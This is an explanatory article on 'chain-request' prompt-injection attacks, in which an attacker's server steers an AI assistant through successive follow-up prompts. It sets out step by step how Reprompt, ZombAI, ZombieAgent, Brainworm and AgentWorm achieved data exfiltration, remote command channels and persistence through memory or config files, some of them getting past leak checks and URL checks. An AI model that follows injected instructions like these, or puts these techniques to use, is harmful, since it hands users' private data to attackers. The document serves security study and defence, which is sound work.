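# Chain-request attacks: how an external server steers a language model through follow-up prompts

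## What must a reader know about models, tools and injected instructions?

A chain-request attack steers an AI system from outside through a series of web requests. The target is a language model, a program that generates text piece by piece, connected to software that can open web pages or use other tools. The attacker plants an instruction where the model is likely to read it, such as on a web page. If the model follows the instruction, it contacts a server that the attacker runs. The server replies with a follow-up prompt, the model's next request carries back the result, and the server bases its next instruction on that result.

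Chain-request attacks rely on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in material it was only meant to process. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that in August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications for the third year running. It also reports that recorded incidents remain relatively few.

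### The context window

A model produces each output using only what it learned in training and the text in front of it, which is called the context window. *Context windows*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the window to "working memory". The window fills up during a conversation because each user message, reply and document stays in it, and all of that text goes back into the model as input for the next output.

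Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic's larger models have windows of up to a million tokens. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens, so a million-token window can hold about 400 pages, and the user's request may be a single sentence among them.

### One turn of a tool loop

A model produces text and nothing else. In the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." To open a page or send an email it needs a tool loop, the cycle in which a model requests an action, software carries the action out, and the result joins the context window. Suppose a user supplies the address of an article and asks for its main findings:

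1. The application passes the user's message to the model, along with a description of the available tools.
2. The model outputs a structured request that names the page-fetching tool and the address to open.
3. Software opens the address and retrieves the page. Depending on the tool, it runs on the application's side or on the model provider's servers.
4. The software adds the text of the page to the context window, with a label that marks it as a tool result.
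5. The model produces its next output from the window as it now stands, question and article together. Here that output is the answer.

The last step can also produce another tool request, and the software then repeats the cycle. When the provider runs the tools, one user message can trigger several searches and fetches before the user sees a reply. Anthropic's fetch tool has no default limit on the number of pages, but a developer can set one, and the provider's loop pauses at a separate limit. A language model that runs in such a loop with some freedom to choose its next action is an agent.

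In the harmless case, the model's next action depends on text a stranger wrote, which is acceptable because the article is there to inform the answer. But nothing in the loop limits the article to that role.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

To help models separate instructions from information, developers label each stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. They also train models to obey the user and to treat tool results as information. But the labels are in the same stream as everything else. As the programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens." In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that current models enforce no security boundary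 inside a prompt, because underneath there is "only ever 'next token'".

Models can confuse pasted text with the user's own words even without an attacker. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, tested 20 models on 300 editing tasks in which a user pastes in a text, asks for a revision, and types a stray remark on the line below. The remark does not belong in the revised text, but every model sometimes put it there. One turned a user's aside about having barely slept into a clause about "a sleepless night" in the middle of a technical question. Claude Opus 4.8 made this kind of mistake in 19% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 29% and GPT-5.6-sol in 32%. Nothing marked where the pasted text stopped, so a human editor would sometimes have had to guess too. Explicit markers around the pasted text cut the three rates to 2%, 3% and 12%, and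 an added instruction to leave out anything outside the markers cut all three to zero. Markers therefore help a good deal, at least when nobody is trying to defeat them.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how labels affect the internal activity of four models. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each label in turn and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label around a given word from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels. The team then took users' words from 200 real conversations and placed them inside the label for tool output. The probe's readings followed how the text sounded rather than its label. On average, it gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88%, depending on the model, and "tool output" at most 20%.

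That measurement also predicted behaviour. The team tried 1,000 times to make an agent send out a file, keeping the command the same and varying its framing. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, rose from 2% where the command registered least as the user's own speech to 70% where it registered most. This is the most direct evidence on why injected instructions work, but the four models have 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and larger ones may work differently inside.

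Better training can narrow the gap. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved that in the usual design it cannot guarantee to close it. Their starting point is a standard result about telling two sources apart. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, the best conceivable detector, working from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, errs at the rate

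$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

The total variation distance (TV) measures how differently the representations of trusted and untrusted text are distributed. It ranges from 0, where the distributions are identical and the detector does no better than chance, to 1, where they never overlap and the detector makes no errors. Some overlap is certain at the model's input, because the word "send" gets the same numerical representation whether the user or a web page supplied it. In later layers, each word's representation also reflects the surrounding text, including labels, and the proof assumes that some overlap remains. Probe results from Ye and colleagues make this assumption reasonable. The rest of the argument is that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that decides on tool use, and that finite training cannot cover the endless ways of encoding one message.

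The theorem rules out a guarantee but does not limit how rare failures can become. It also does not cover designs that enforce the separation by other means: processing trusted and untrusted text in separate pipelines, blocking untrusted text from the parts of the computation that control actions, or having a program outside the model decide on each tool call. *ASIDE* (2025) gives a token a different internal representation when it belongs to data. This improved separation and lowered attack success on several open models, but only in single-turn tests, whereas a chain-request takes several turns.

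Injected instructions often fail despite the missing boundary. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the data-theft attempts on ChatGPT that the company knows of fail because the model refuses. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 720 injection attempts against three recent Claude models in Claude Code, a programming agent, with its automatic safety checks on, and none succeeded. Willison, who had predicted a disaster with coding agents for 2026, would "dearly like to be proved wrong" but wants more independent confirmation first.

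### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something that overrides the developer's instructions to the model. In January 2024, the delivery firm DPD switched off its customer-service bot after customers found that it would swear on command. The incident, which Willison cites from *The Economist*, embarrassed DPD but exposed nobody's data.

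A chain-request normally begins with indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker with no access to the system targets its user by hiding instructions in content that the model will read on the user's behalf. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One candidate puts hidden text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model complies, although the recruiter typed nothing wrong and saw nothing odd. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. The economics favour the attacker because, as *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out, one poisoned page can reach every user whose software retrieves it.

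People in the field use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" loosely. Willison coined "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases, and uses it only for attacks that mix trusted and untrusted text. He considers jailbreaking, which means talking a model out of its safety rules, a different problem. The two can occur together, since an attacker may need to jailbreak the model before it will follow an injected instruction, but an instruction to do something the model does routinely may not require a jailbreak.

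Injected text doesn't have to look like a command. OpenAI finds that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with plausible stories. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such attack on ChatGPT. It was an email that read like a colleague's follow-up on restructuring paperwork and mentioned in passing that the assistant had authority to submit an employee's details. In tests where the user made a suitable request, the attack worked half the time.

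### Fetching an address also sends it

Opening a web page sends information to the server as well as retrieving the page. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the server learns the full address the visitor requested, and that servers commonly log these addresses. An address can contain data besides the page's location. When someone uses a search site, for example, the address usually includes the search term.

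An attacker can use a web address to collect private data. If an injected instruction leads a model to add a user's email address or the title of a private document to a web address and then open it, the attacker can read the addition in the server's log, even if no useful page comes back. The software may send the request in the background, while it loads an image or previews a link, and the model's visible answer can look harmless. Willison calls the possible routes "almost limitless", since any tool that can make a web request will work, and so will a link that the user clicks.

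Providers therefore restrict which addresses a model may open. Anthropic does not let its fetch tool open addresses that the model composed, but warns that some risk remains. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got past the restriction in Claude's chat product and extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since further restricted which addresses the tool can open.

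### Willison's three conditions

In 2025 Willison described three conditions that together create a risk of data theft, which he called the lethal trifecta. The system reads untrusted content, has access to private data, and can communicate outward. When all three hold, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes the model collect private data and send it to the attacker. GitHub's official connector, which lets AI systems work with software projects, met all three conditions by itself. It could read public comments that anyone can post, open private projects, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

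A chain-request attack depends more heavily on the three conditions than a single theft does. Untrusted content carries the opening prompt and every follow-up prompt, since the server's replies are also untrusted. The outward channel is used for the first contact and to send each result to the server. A web-fetching tool supplies both, so an ordinary browsing assistant already meets two of the three conditions. The third condition, private data, gives the server something to learn and steal. Without it, the exchange could still mislead the user or misuse a tool, but the server would have little information about the user on which to base its next instruction.

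OpenAI uses two broader conditions, a source (some way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). These also cover attacks that don't steal data. An injected instruction to delete files, for example, does damage without sending any data out, so a system that lacks one of Willison's conditions is protected against data theft but not against every kind of harm.

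Three terms from older computer security describe what an attacker does with these openings. Exfiltration is moving data out to someone not entitled to it. Command and control, or C2, is the channel through which an attacker sends new orders to a compromised system and receives results. Persistence means that an attacker's instructions last beyond a single model response, or beyond the session. Within a conversation, persistence takes no special effort, because an injected instruction ordinarily stays in the context window and is part of the input for each later response.

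## How does the server steer the model from one request to the next?

The term "chain-request" comes from *Reprompt* (2026), in which the data-security company Varonis demonstrated an attack on Microsoft Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's AI assistant, included with Windows and the Edge browser. One click on a genuine Microsoft link could make Copilot start sending personal information to a server that the researchers controlled. The server included the next question for Copilot in each reply.

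### Reprompt, step by step

A link to Copilot can carry a prompt, much as a link to a search engine can carry a search term. This feature lets people share ready-made questions, but it also lets an attacker write the prompt. Researchers at the security companies Tenable and LayerX had already looked at the same feature in ChatGPT and Perplexity. The link in Reprompt led to Microsoft's site, so checking the domain would not have warned anyone. Copilot opened in a session where the victim was already signed in and treated the attacker's prompt as the victim's own.

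Varonis writes that the prompt ran as soon as the page loaded. In *CoSnitch* (2026), an article about a later flaw in the same product, Varonis writes that a prompt in a link only fills the input box, and that the user must still press Enter unless the attacker adds something more. Varonis doesn't explain the difference, but Microsoft may have changed Copilot between the two investigations.

The opening prompt told Copilot to insert the user's name into a web address on the researchers' server, open that address, and carry on with whatever came back. Copilot's check against leaking personal data covered only the first request, and the researchers got past it. The published exchange then runs as follows:

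1. Copilot opens the address that contains the user's name. The server's reply asks for the user's local time.
2. Copilot opens a new address that contains the time. The reply asks for the user's city and country.
3. Copilot sends the location. The reply asks for everything Copilot has learned about the user.
4. Copilot sends what it has. The reply asks for a summary of the user's last conversation.
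5. Copilot sends the summary.

Each reply from the server asked Copilot for a piece of data and sent it back to the server for another instruction, according to SecurityWeek's *New 'Reprompt' Attack Silently Siphons Microsoft Copilot Data*. Copilot could deliver the data and fetch the next instruction in one web request, because opening a web address also sends the server any data written into that address. Apart from the failed leak check, the whole exchange used an ordinary function of the product.

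Varonis developed the chain because a single request had two drawbacks for an attacker. Anyone who read the opening prompt could see which data the attacker wanted, and each click produced only one answer. With follow-up prompts, the link mentions only one thing the attacker wants, the user's name.

Because the opening prompt came through the link, it arrived as the user's message and had an authority that text on a web page normally lacks. It asked Copilot to follow the server's pages. Even a model that perfectly ranks users above web pages could still go wrong, because the user appears to have asked for this. The Hacker News (2026) attributes Reprompt to the general inability of such systems to tell a user's own instructions from those that arrive in a request. That is true of the opening prompt, but it was easier to get Copilot to follow the later prompts because the apparent user had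 already asked it to.

Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft on 31 August 2025, and Microsoft released a fix on 13 January 2026, according to Red Hot Cyber. Varonis published its account the next day. The flaw did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that businesses use. A Microsoft spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the company had rolled out protections against this scenario and was working on others against similar techniques. Malwarebytes' *"Reprompt" attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

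### What Varonis showed and what it claimed

The four published follow-ups are a fixed list, so every user would get the same next question regardless of the previous answer. The address of each request after the first included a stage number, so the server could return the right page without storing earlier requests. The third question does produce a different result for each user, but Copilot selects that content by gathering whatever information it has.

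Varonis also claims that the server can choose its questions based on earlier responses. For example, it could detect the victim's industry and then probe for more sensitive details. The mechanism allows this, because ordinary software can read each answer before sending the next page, but the article doesn't demonstrate it. The article also doesn't demonstrate questions about the files a user opened that day or the user's holiday plans, which Varonis lists as things an attacker could ask. It gives no success rates, including how often Copilot completed all five requests.

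Varonis also writes that there is "no limit to the amount or type of data" that an attacker could take. Taken literally, this is wrong. Copilot can send only what it knows or can look up for that user, a web address holds a limited amount of text, and the context window eventually fills. A more defensible version is that the opening prompt sets no limit. Someone who inspects the link cannot work out from it what the server will ask for later, and that follows from the design whether or not the server adapts. (It is also Varonis's explanation for why monitoring on the user's device would miss the theft.)

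In 2026 Varonis published two more ways to steal data from Copilot, and neither demonstration used follow-up prompts from a server. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) describes an attack on the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. Like Reprompt, the attack began with a prompt inside a genuine Microsoft link. Reprompt had not affected the business product, but this attack did, to the researchers' surprise. Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and put the title of an email into the address of an image. The request for that image carried the title out, and the attacker's server logged it. Microsoft fixed the flaw. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft saw no evidence of malicious use.

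SearchLeak could not easily have become a chain-request. Copilot had no internet access, as Varonis later noted, and the data got out through the browser and another Microsoft service. The attacker's server sent its responses to that service, and they never reached Copilot's context window, so the attacker could receive data but could not ask for more.

CoSnitch also affected Copilot Personal. In the data-theft demonstration, the assistant read from a connected Gmail account and then opened the attacker's address itself. The server's reply could in principle have contained another instruction, but the server only logged the address, and the opening prompt specified the whole theft. Varonis asserts that a prompt delivered this way could run "multi-turn chains" to completion but doesn't show one. CoSnitch also included an attack on Copilot's long-term memory that needs no server after the first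 contact. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, a month before the Reprompt fix, and Microsoft patched CoSnitch on 18 August 2026. For about seven months after the Reprompt fix, a link could therefore still make Copilot Personal send private data to an outside server. It is unknown whether Copilot would also have kept following instructions in the server's replies during that time.

In a chain-request attack, new instructions come back from the server between requests. An attack can involve many steps or requests without this feature. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a one-click attack on Rovo, the assistant of the workplace-software company Atlassian. A single prompt was usually enough to make Rovo find and summarise sensitive data, and a built-in research agent could then browse and post by itself. That agent may take many steps, but it plans them from the instructions it already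 has. Varonis said in August 2026 that it didn't need chain-requests for the attack. The Hacker News describes another attack, ZombieAgent, which sent data out of ChatGPT one character at a time, using a list that the attacker had supplied in advance.

Follow-up prompts are optional for simple theft. They help when the attacker doesn't know in advance what the victim has, wants to keep the real questions out of the opening prompt, or expects some attempts to fail.

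### The exchange in general form

The same few operations repeat at every turn, whatever the product. Let $c_t$ stand for the contents of the context window at turn $t$. The model produces a request $r_t$, which carries some data $d_t$ to the server. The server picks a reply $s_t$, and the software adds both the request and the reply to the window:

$$r_t \sim M(c_t), \qquad s_t = S(d_1, d_2, \dots, d_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = c_t + r_t + s_t$$

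$M$ is the model, and $\sim$ means that its output is partly random, so the same context can lead to a request one time and a refusal another. $S$ is the attacker's rule for choosing replies, which can use everything the server has received so far. The plus signs join new text to the old.

In Reprompt, $c_1$ contained the opening prompt and the information Copilot already had about the user. The data $d_1$ was the user's name, and $s_1$ was the question about the time. By the time Copilot reached the question about the last conversation, its context held the opening prompt, the earlier follow-ups and a record of having answered them. The server's later replies can be short because the text explaining why the model should open another address is still in the context window.

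The server receives $d_1$ to $d_t$ but never the context itself, so the attacker learns about the user only through the answers to well-chosen questions. Each request that arrives also confirms that the model followed the last instruction. The model has all the instructions so far but none of the later ones. When Copilot sent the time of day, it had no indication in its context that a question about private conversations would come three steps later.

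Indirect prompt injection is usually described without this back-and-forth. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), for example, describes an attacker who need not interact with the agent while it runs. In a chain-request, the attacker's side has to be active during the run, even if only as a program on a server. If that server adapts to the model's answers, the next instruction may not exist until the latest answer arrives. An investigator who saved the poisoned page beforehand would have only the beginning of the attack.

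*AttriGuard* (2026) comes closer. It assumes an attacker who can manipulate only what tools return, not the agent's internals or direct inputs. Its formal version covers a single step, but malicious content may appear in any subset of the tool results during a run. A chain-request fits that description from the first reply onward, because each result from the attacker's server contains an injected instruction. The function $S$ adds the link between these results, so that what the model sends at one turn can determine what it reads at the next.

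For the chain to continue, several things have to go right at each turn:

| What the turn needs | What ends the chain |
|---|---|
| The server's last reply enters the context window as text | The software discards the reply or only displays it, as with an image |
| The model treats the reply as an instruction | The model refuses, or merely summarises the page for the user |
| The model has the requested data or can look it up | The data doesn't exist or lies outside the user's permissions |
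| The software lets the request out with the data in it | A filter removes the data or rejects the address |
| The attacker's server answers | A hosting company shuts the server down, a network blocks it, or the attacker has enough |
| The tool loop allows another turn | The loop reaches its limit, the window fills, or the user stops the run |

The server can recover from some of these failures. If the user has no calendar, the model may send back an empty answer, and the server can ask about something else. If a filter removes the data but lets the request through, the server can detect that the data is missing and change its question. A refusal is more serious for the attacker because the server can only respond to the model's requests, so it cannot continue the attack if the model stops making them.

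Varonis reports that in Reprompt, the exchange continued after the victim had closed the Copilot tab, so the table does not list closing the page as a separate way to stop the run.

### Fixed scripts and adapting servers

The simplest rule $S$ is a fixed script, which ignores the answers and returns the next item on a list. The published Reprompt stages are an example. A more elaborate script can branch, with a prepared follow-up for each answer its author expects. An adapting server works out its next question after the answer arrives. Varonis's wider claims about Reprompt depend on adaptation, and so does the term chain-request under a strict definition. The published stages show a channel that a server could use to adapt, but they use it to run a script.

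An invented example gives a sense of what adaptation saves. Suppose an attacker wants to ask three questions, each has ten possible answers, and the best next question depends on all the answers so far. There is one first question. The second needs a version for each of the ten possible answers, and the third needs a version for each of the hundred possible pairs of answers. A script that covers every case must hold

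$$1 + 10 + 100 = 111$$

questions, of which any one victim's assistant receives three. An adapting server needs only those three, because it composes each one when it is due. With a fourth level the script grows to 1,111 questions, and with a fifth to 11,111, while the adapting server asks four and five.

The main benefit is that the attacker has less to plan for. A server can easily store 11,111 short pages, but someone has to anticipate 11,111 situations to write them. Real answers are also free text, which rarely fits into ten categories. If the attacker has no server that replies, the opening prompt has to contain the whole script, and a link containing 111 questions would look very odd.

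The example overstates the advantage of an adapting server because it assumes that the model only answers questions, when a language model can also choose them. An attacker could write a single instruction to find and send whatever looks most valuable, and the model would adapt its search to what it found. The third stage of Reprompt worked roughly like this, as did the RovoBlast attack, in which the assistant did most of the searching. Comparing an adapting server with one well-written general instruction would be more informative than comparing it with a list of 111 questions, but none of the Varonis articles includes that comparison.

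An adapting server still has some advantages over a model left to itself. It can use information from outside the conversation, for example by checking whether a stolen password works before asking for another. The attacker's priorities can stay on the server, where neither the victim nor the model's provider can read them. When a request arrives without the data, the server can try a different question, whereas an opening prompt could include that alternative only if its author had foreseen the problem.

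The clearest demonstration of adaptation came seven months after Reprompt, with a person in place of the server. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack by the security company Rubrik on Microsoft 365 Copilot. A user asks Copilot about a document that contains hidden instructions. These lead Copilot to run code, the code escapes its isolated environment, and a channel opens to the attacker. Without any further action from the victim, a human operator then reads each of Copilot's complete answers, decides what to ask next, and types it in.

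Lahav calls this capability "remote prompt execution" and presents ChatMate as its first public documentation, though Rubrik, which developed ChatMate independently of Reprompt, regards the control loops in the two attacks as closely related. Lahav notes that the Reprompt article describes follow-ups that depend on earlier responses but does not publicly demonstrate a general-purpose channel with a human operator. Reprompt used Copilot's ability to open web pages, which Microsoft had intended it to have, while ChatMate had to break out of an environment without network access and build its own channel.

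ChatMate's $d_t$ also carried much more information. The Reprompt server received a name, a time or a summary short enough to fit in a web address, while the ChatMate operator received the assistant's full response. This matters most when a request fails, because the operator would receive a refusal like any other response and could rephrase the request. A server that depends on page requests may receive nothing when the assistant refuses.

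Varonis calls the chain-request method scalable, which is fair for a fixed script because it can handle thousands of victims at once. But a fixed script doesn't adapt. A human operator does, though only in a few conversations at a time. An attack that both adapts and scales would need a program to choose the follow-ups, most obviously another language model. This would probably not be hard to build, but neither Varonis nor Lahav demonstrates it.

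### Why long chains are fragile

Each extra turn gives the attacker another answer and the chain another chance to break. A second invented example shows how quickly the risk adds up. Suppose that a model complies with 90% of follow-up prompts, where complying means that it does what the prompt asks and the request reaches the server. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten steps of a chain succeed is

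$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

A model that nearly always complies thus completes the full chain only about a third of the time. Now give each step one retry. A step fails only if both attempts fail, which happens with probability $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, so each step succeeds 99% of the time, and

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$$

The same calculation for other lengths shows that retries matter more as the chain grows:

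| Steps in the chain | All succeed, no retry | All succeed, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |

The figures depend just as much on how often the model complies. If it complied half the time instead of 90%, a ten-step chain would succeed about once in a thousand attempts without retries, and about 6% of the time with one retry per step. A safeguard far too weak to stop a single theft could therefore still make a long chain impractical.

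A broken chain can still give the attacker something useful, because the server collects data at each step. In the 90% example without retries, a chain completes 5.9 of its ten steps on average. In Reprompt, a chain that stopped after the third request would already have delivered the user's name, local time and location. The 35% figure matters when the attacker needs the last step, for instance because the earlier steps only gather what it requires.

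If the model refuses to make a request, the server cannot start a retry, so the instruction to try again must already be in the context window. Reprompt's opening prompt included such an instruction. If the request arrives without the data, the server can prompt the model again.

The calculation makes two doubtful independence assumptions. One is that success at one step does not affect the chance of success at the next. Multiplying the rates does not require this assumption if the 90% is the success rate among chains that have already reached the step in question. But researchers often test injected instructions one at a time, in a fresh conversation, and a model may behave differently there than at the seventh turn of a long exchange.

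A chain of requests may affect the model differently from a single request, partly because earlier instructions stay in the context window. *AgentSys* (2026) treats persistence as a critical feature of indirect prompt injection, because injected instructions enter the agent's working memory. By the seventh turn, the context contains six earlier instructions and a record of the model following them, which may make the next step look routine. The questions in Reprompt move from the time of day to a private conversation, which would suit such an effect, although Varonis didn't test whether the order mattered. But six requests for personal data from the same unknown server are also more suspicious than one, and a model that overlooked the first might notice the pattern by the seventh.

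Sessions can also differ from one another in ways that affect every step. At one extreme, 90% of sessions run on a configuration that always complies and the other 10% on one that never does. A test of any single step would again find 90% compliance, but all ten steps would succeed in 90% of sessions instead of 35%, because a session that passes the first step passes all of them. At the other extreme, every session fails at exactly one of the ten steps, with failures spread evenly across the steps. Each step would still succeed 90% of the time, but no session would complete the chain. A single-step rate of 90% is therefore compatible with a whole-chain rate anywhere from 0 to 90%.

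The other doubtful assumption is that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. This may be roughly true if the first attempt failed because of randomness in the model's output. But a refusal stays in the context window and may make another refusal more likely, and a filter that rejects an address by a fixed rule will reject it every time. Retries also don't help in the extreme case of the two configurations, because any session that refuses the first attempt will refuse the second.

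## How can the server keep control after the conversation ends?

A follow-up prompt works only while it is in the context window. When the user starts a new conversation, the new window doesn't include that prompt, so the chain ends even if the attacker's server is still running. Nothing in the published Reprompt exchange would have carried over to a new conversation.

To regain control without a second click or a second poisoned page, the attacker needs the victim's own software to put an instruction in front of the model again. Two ordinary features can do this. Many assistants have a memory, meaning notes or settings that the software saves in one conversation and loads in later ones. Some agents also run scheduled tasks, which start on a timer with nobody typing anything. Whether or not persistence is a precondition for command and control, these features determine how long the attacker's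 control can last:

| Form of control | What triggers the next contact | What usually ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Within a session | The server's last reply | The session ends or the model refuses |
| Through memory | The user starts a conversation or sends a message | Someone deletes the saved instruction, or the model ignores it |
| Through a scheduled task | A timer | Someone deletes the task or shuts the agent down |

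### The first tests, on mock applications

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues tested remote control and persistence on a chat application they had built around GPT-4. The application had tools for searching, opening URLs, handling email and saving notes. Every tool returned content the team had prepared, so the model never contacted a real server.

In the remote-control test, a model had already accepted an injected instruction to fetch new commands from a mock attacker's server before answering the user. The commands told it to talk like a pirate, and it greeted the user with "Arrr, me hearty!" In the team's design, the model repeats the fetch at every user request, so an attacker could change its behaviour at any time by editing what the server returns. The team noted that the channel could also carry information back to the attacker, but didn't test this.

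In a separate test, an injected instruction led the model to save part of the attack in its notes. After the team reset the application, the model behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from its notes. The pirate accent then returned. The saved text contained no instruction to contact a server, so the two tests showed persistence and remote control separately, but not together.

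Both payloads were harmless. The team did not measure success rates but reported that its prompts often worked on the first attempt. It also tried other attacks on a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, and saw injected instructions last through a conversation, but it did not try remote control there.

### Instructions in ChatGPT's memory

In 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory, which stores facts about a user and adds them to later conversations. Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in May that a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a matter of model safety rather than security, according to his Embrace The Red blog post *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. In June he sent OpenAI a demonstration in which a saved instruction made the ChatGPT app for Mac send everything the user typed, and every answer, to his server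 in all later conversations.

OpenAI fixed the app that September by blocking the route the data had taken, but Rehberger warned that an untrusted page could still write to memory.

Rehberger's server had only received data until he added orders in an attack he calls ZombAI, which he reported to OpenAI in early October 2024 and describes in Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*. The attack began when a user asked ChatGPT to look at a page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss problems. Text on the page led ChatGPT to save an instruction in its memory. From then on, whenever the user started a conversation or said hello, ChatGPT opened another GitHub page and followed the order it found there. The pages were numbered, and ChatGPT kept count in its memory so it would open the next one each time. Rehberger had planned one contact a day but increased the frequency for the demonstration.

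The first order changed the user's name in ChatGPT's memory. A later one made ChatGPT generate an image from its memory, which earlier orders had changed to describe a 102-year-old called Neo living in the Matrix. The attacker could therefore build on previous changes.

Rehberger needed a second destination to get data out. Anyone can post on GitHub, but only its owner, Microsoft, can read the server logs, so he could not see anything ChatGPT sent there. To make ChatGPT send data to a server he could read, he had to get past OpenAI's check on web addresses. Reprompt used one server to send orders and collect data, but a ZombAI operator has to post orders in one place and read the stolen data in another. A public page also shows every visitor the same text, so it is better suited to giving many accounts the same order than to questioning one person. Rehberger describes ZombAI as the foundation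 of a new kind of botnet, a network of hijacked machines under one attacker's control, but his examples all concern a single user and he gives no success rate.

Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* reports no fix. In 2025 Rehberger found that he could still exploit some of the weaknesses he had reported the previous October, and he used one to extract a user's chat history. He had asked OpenAI several times for an update and received none, although he could see that the company was changing its address check.

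*ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes two limits that OpenAI had also placed on memory itself by September 2025. ChatGPT would not open an attacker's web address that came from its memory, as ZombAI had required. It also would not use memory in the same chat as a connector, a link to an outside service such as Gmail. Radware got past these limits by saving a rule in memory that made ChatGPT look for a particular email from the attacker every time the user sent a message, and carry out whatever the email asked. The victim's inbox replaced the GitHub pages as the source of new instructions. In one demonstration, the researchers altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give misleading medical advice. Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

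Since January 2026, ChatGPT has automatically opened only URLs that an independent index has already found on the public web. For any other URL, it must try a different site or ask the user first. OpenAI introduced the rule to stop private data from leaking through URLs, and cautions that a permitted page may still contain harmful instructions. The rule therefore does more to keep results from reaching an attacker's server than to keep the server's instructions from reaching ChatGPT. It is unclear from these accounts whether an untrusted document can still write to ChatGPT's memory.

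An injected command written to an agent's memory may not last, because much depends on how the agent stores what it has read. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zombie Agents* with agents that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. Each agent did tasks that led it to a poisoned web page, then 20 unrelated tasks. Agents that stored their history word for word carried out the attacker's command in about 77% of the later tasks. For agents that stored only lessons or summaries, the rate was between 3% and 15%, because summarising often removed the injected text as noise. The team doesn't regard summarising as a reliable defence, since a summary can also turn an injected command into a standing rule.

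In one set of tests, the agent's memory held only the most recent text. Ordinary injections disappeared once newer material pushed them out. The team's injection remained throughout because it made the agent keep returning to the attacker's page and rereading the instructions. A server can therefore help an attack persist as well as direct it, because the saved text only has to trigger the next visit. However, the test conditions favoured the attacker. For agents that search a large database of memories, the first phase consisted of 300 tasks chosen to lead to the poisoned page.

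### Files that an agent loads at every start

Agents that run on a user's own computer often keep their memory in ordinary text files. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that can run commands and use messaging apps, these include a file of operating rules and another describing the agent's personality. The software adds both to the model's basic instructions at the start of every session without checking who wrote them. Text that an attacker gets into such a file therefore has more authority than the same text on a web page. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attack methods, lists changes to an agent's configuration among the common techniques in its OpenClaw investigations.

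Turner (2026), in *Brainworm*, built a working control channel from one such file. When a user opened a session with a programming agent such as Claude Code, the agent loaded the file, registered with Turner's server and began requesting tasks. It worked on them in the background while the user continued the session. One task was to survey the devices on the local network. The attack used only a written description of how the agent should behave, without a separate malicious program. Turner put the file in place by hand, so the demonstration doesn't cover how an attacker would gain the access needed to plant it. The attack was also easy to see on the user's screen, and Claude's safeguards sometimes caught it.

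Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, measured how often agents accept instructions of this kind. In their tests on OpenClaw, an infected agent tried to persuade another agent in a shared chat to add the attacker's text to its own file of operating rules. The infected agent made the attempt through a web page, an add-on or a direct message. The text carried one of three payloads, which collected information about the computer, wasted its resources, or made the agent fetch an order from the attacker's server and carry it out. The team ran 50 trials of each combination of route and payload on each of five models, for a total of 2,250.

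A trial counted as a success only if the text reached the file, the payload ran after a restart, and the newly infected agent passed the text on. By that standard 63% of all trials succeeded, and 57% of those with the server payload. Because an agent could take the attacker's order without spreading the infection, the share that took orders may have been higher than 57%. The average also conceals large differences between models:

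| Model | Success with the server payload | Success with all payloads |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69% | 78% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 51% | 56% |
| GLM-5 | 47% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 26% | 40% |

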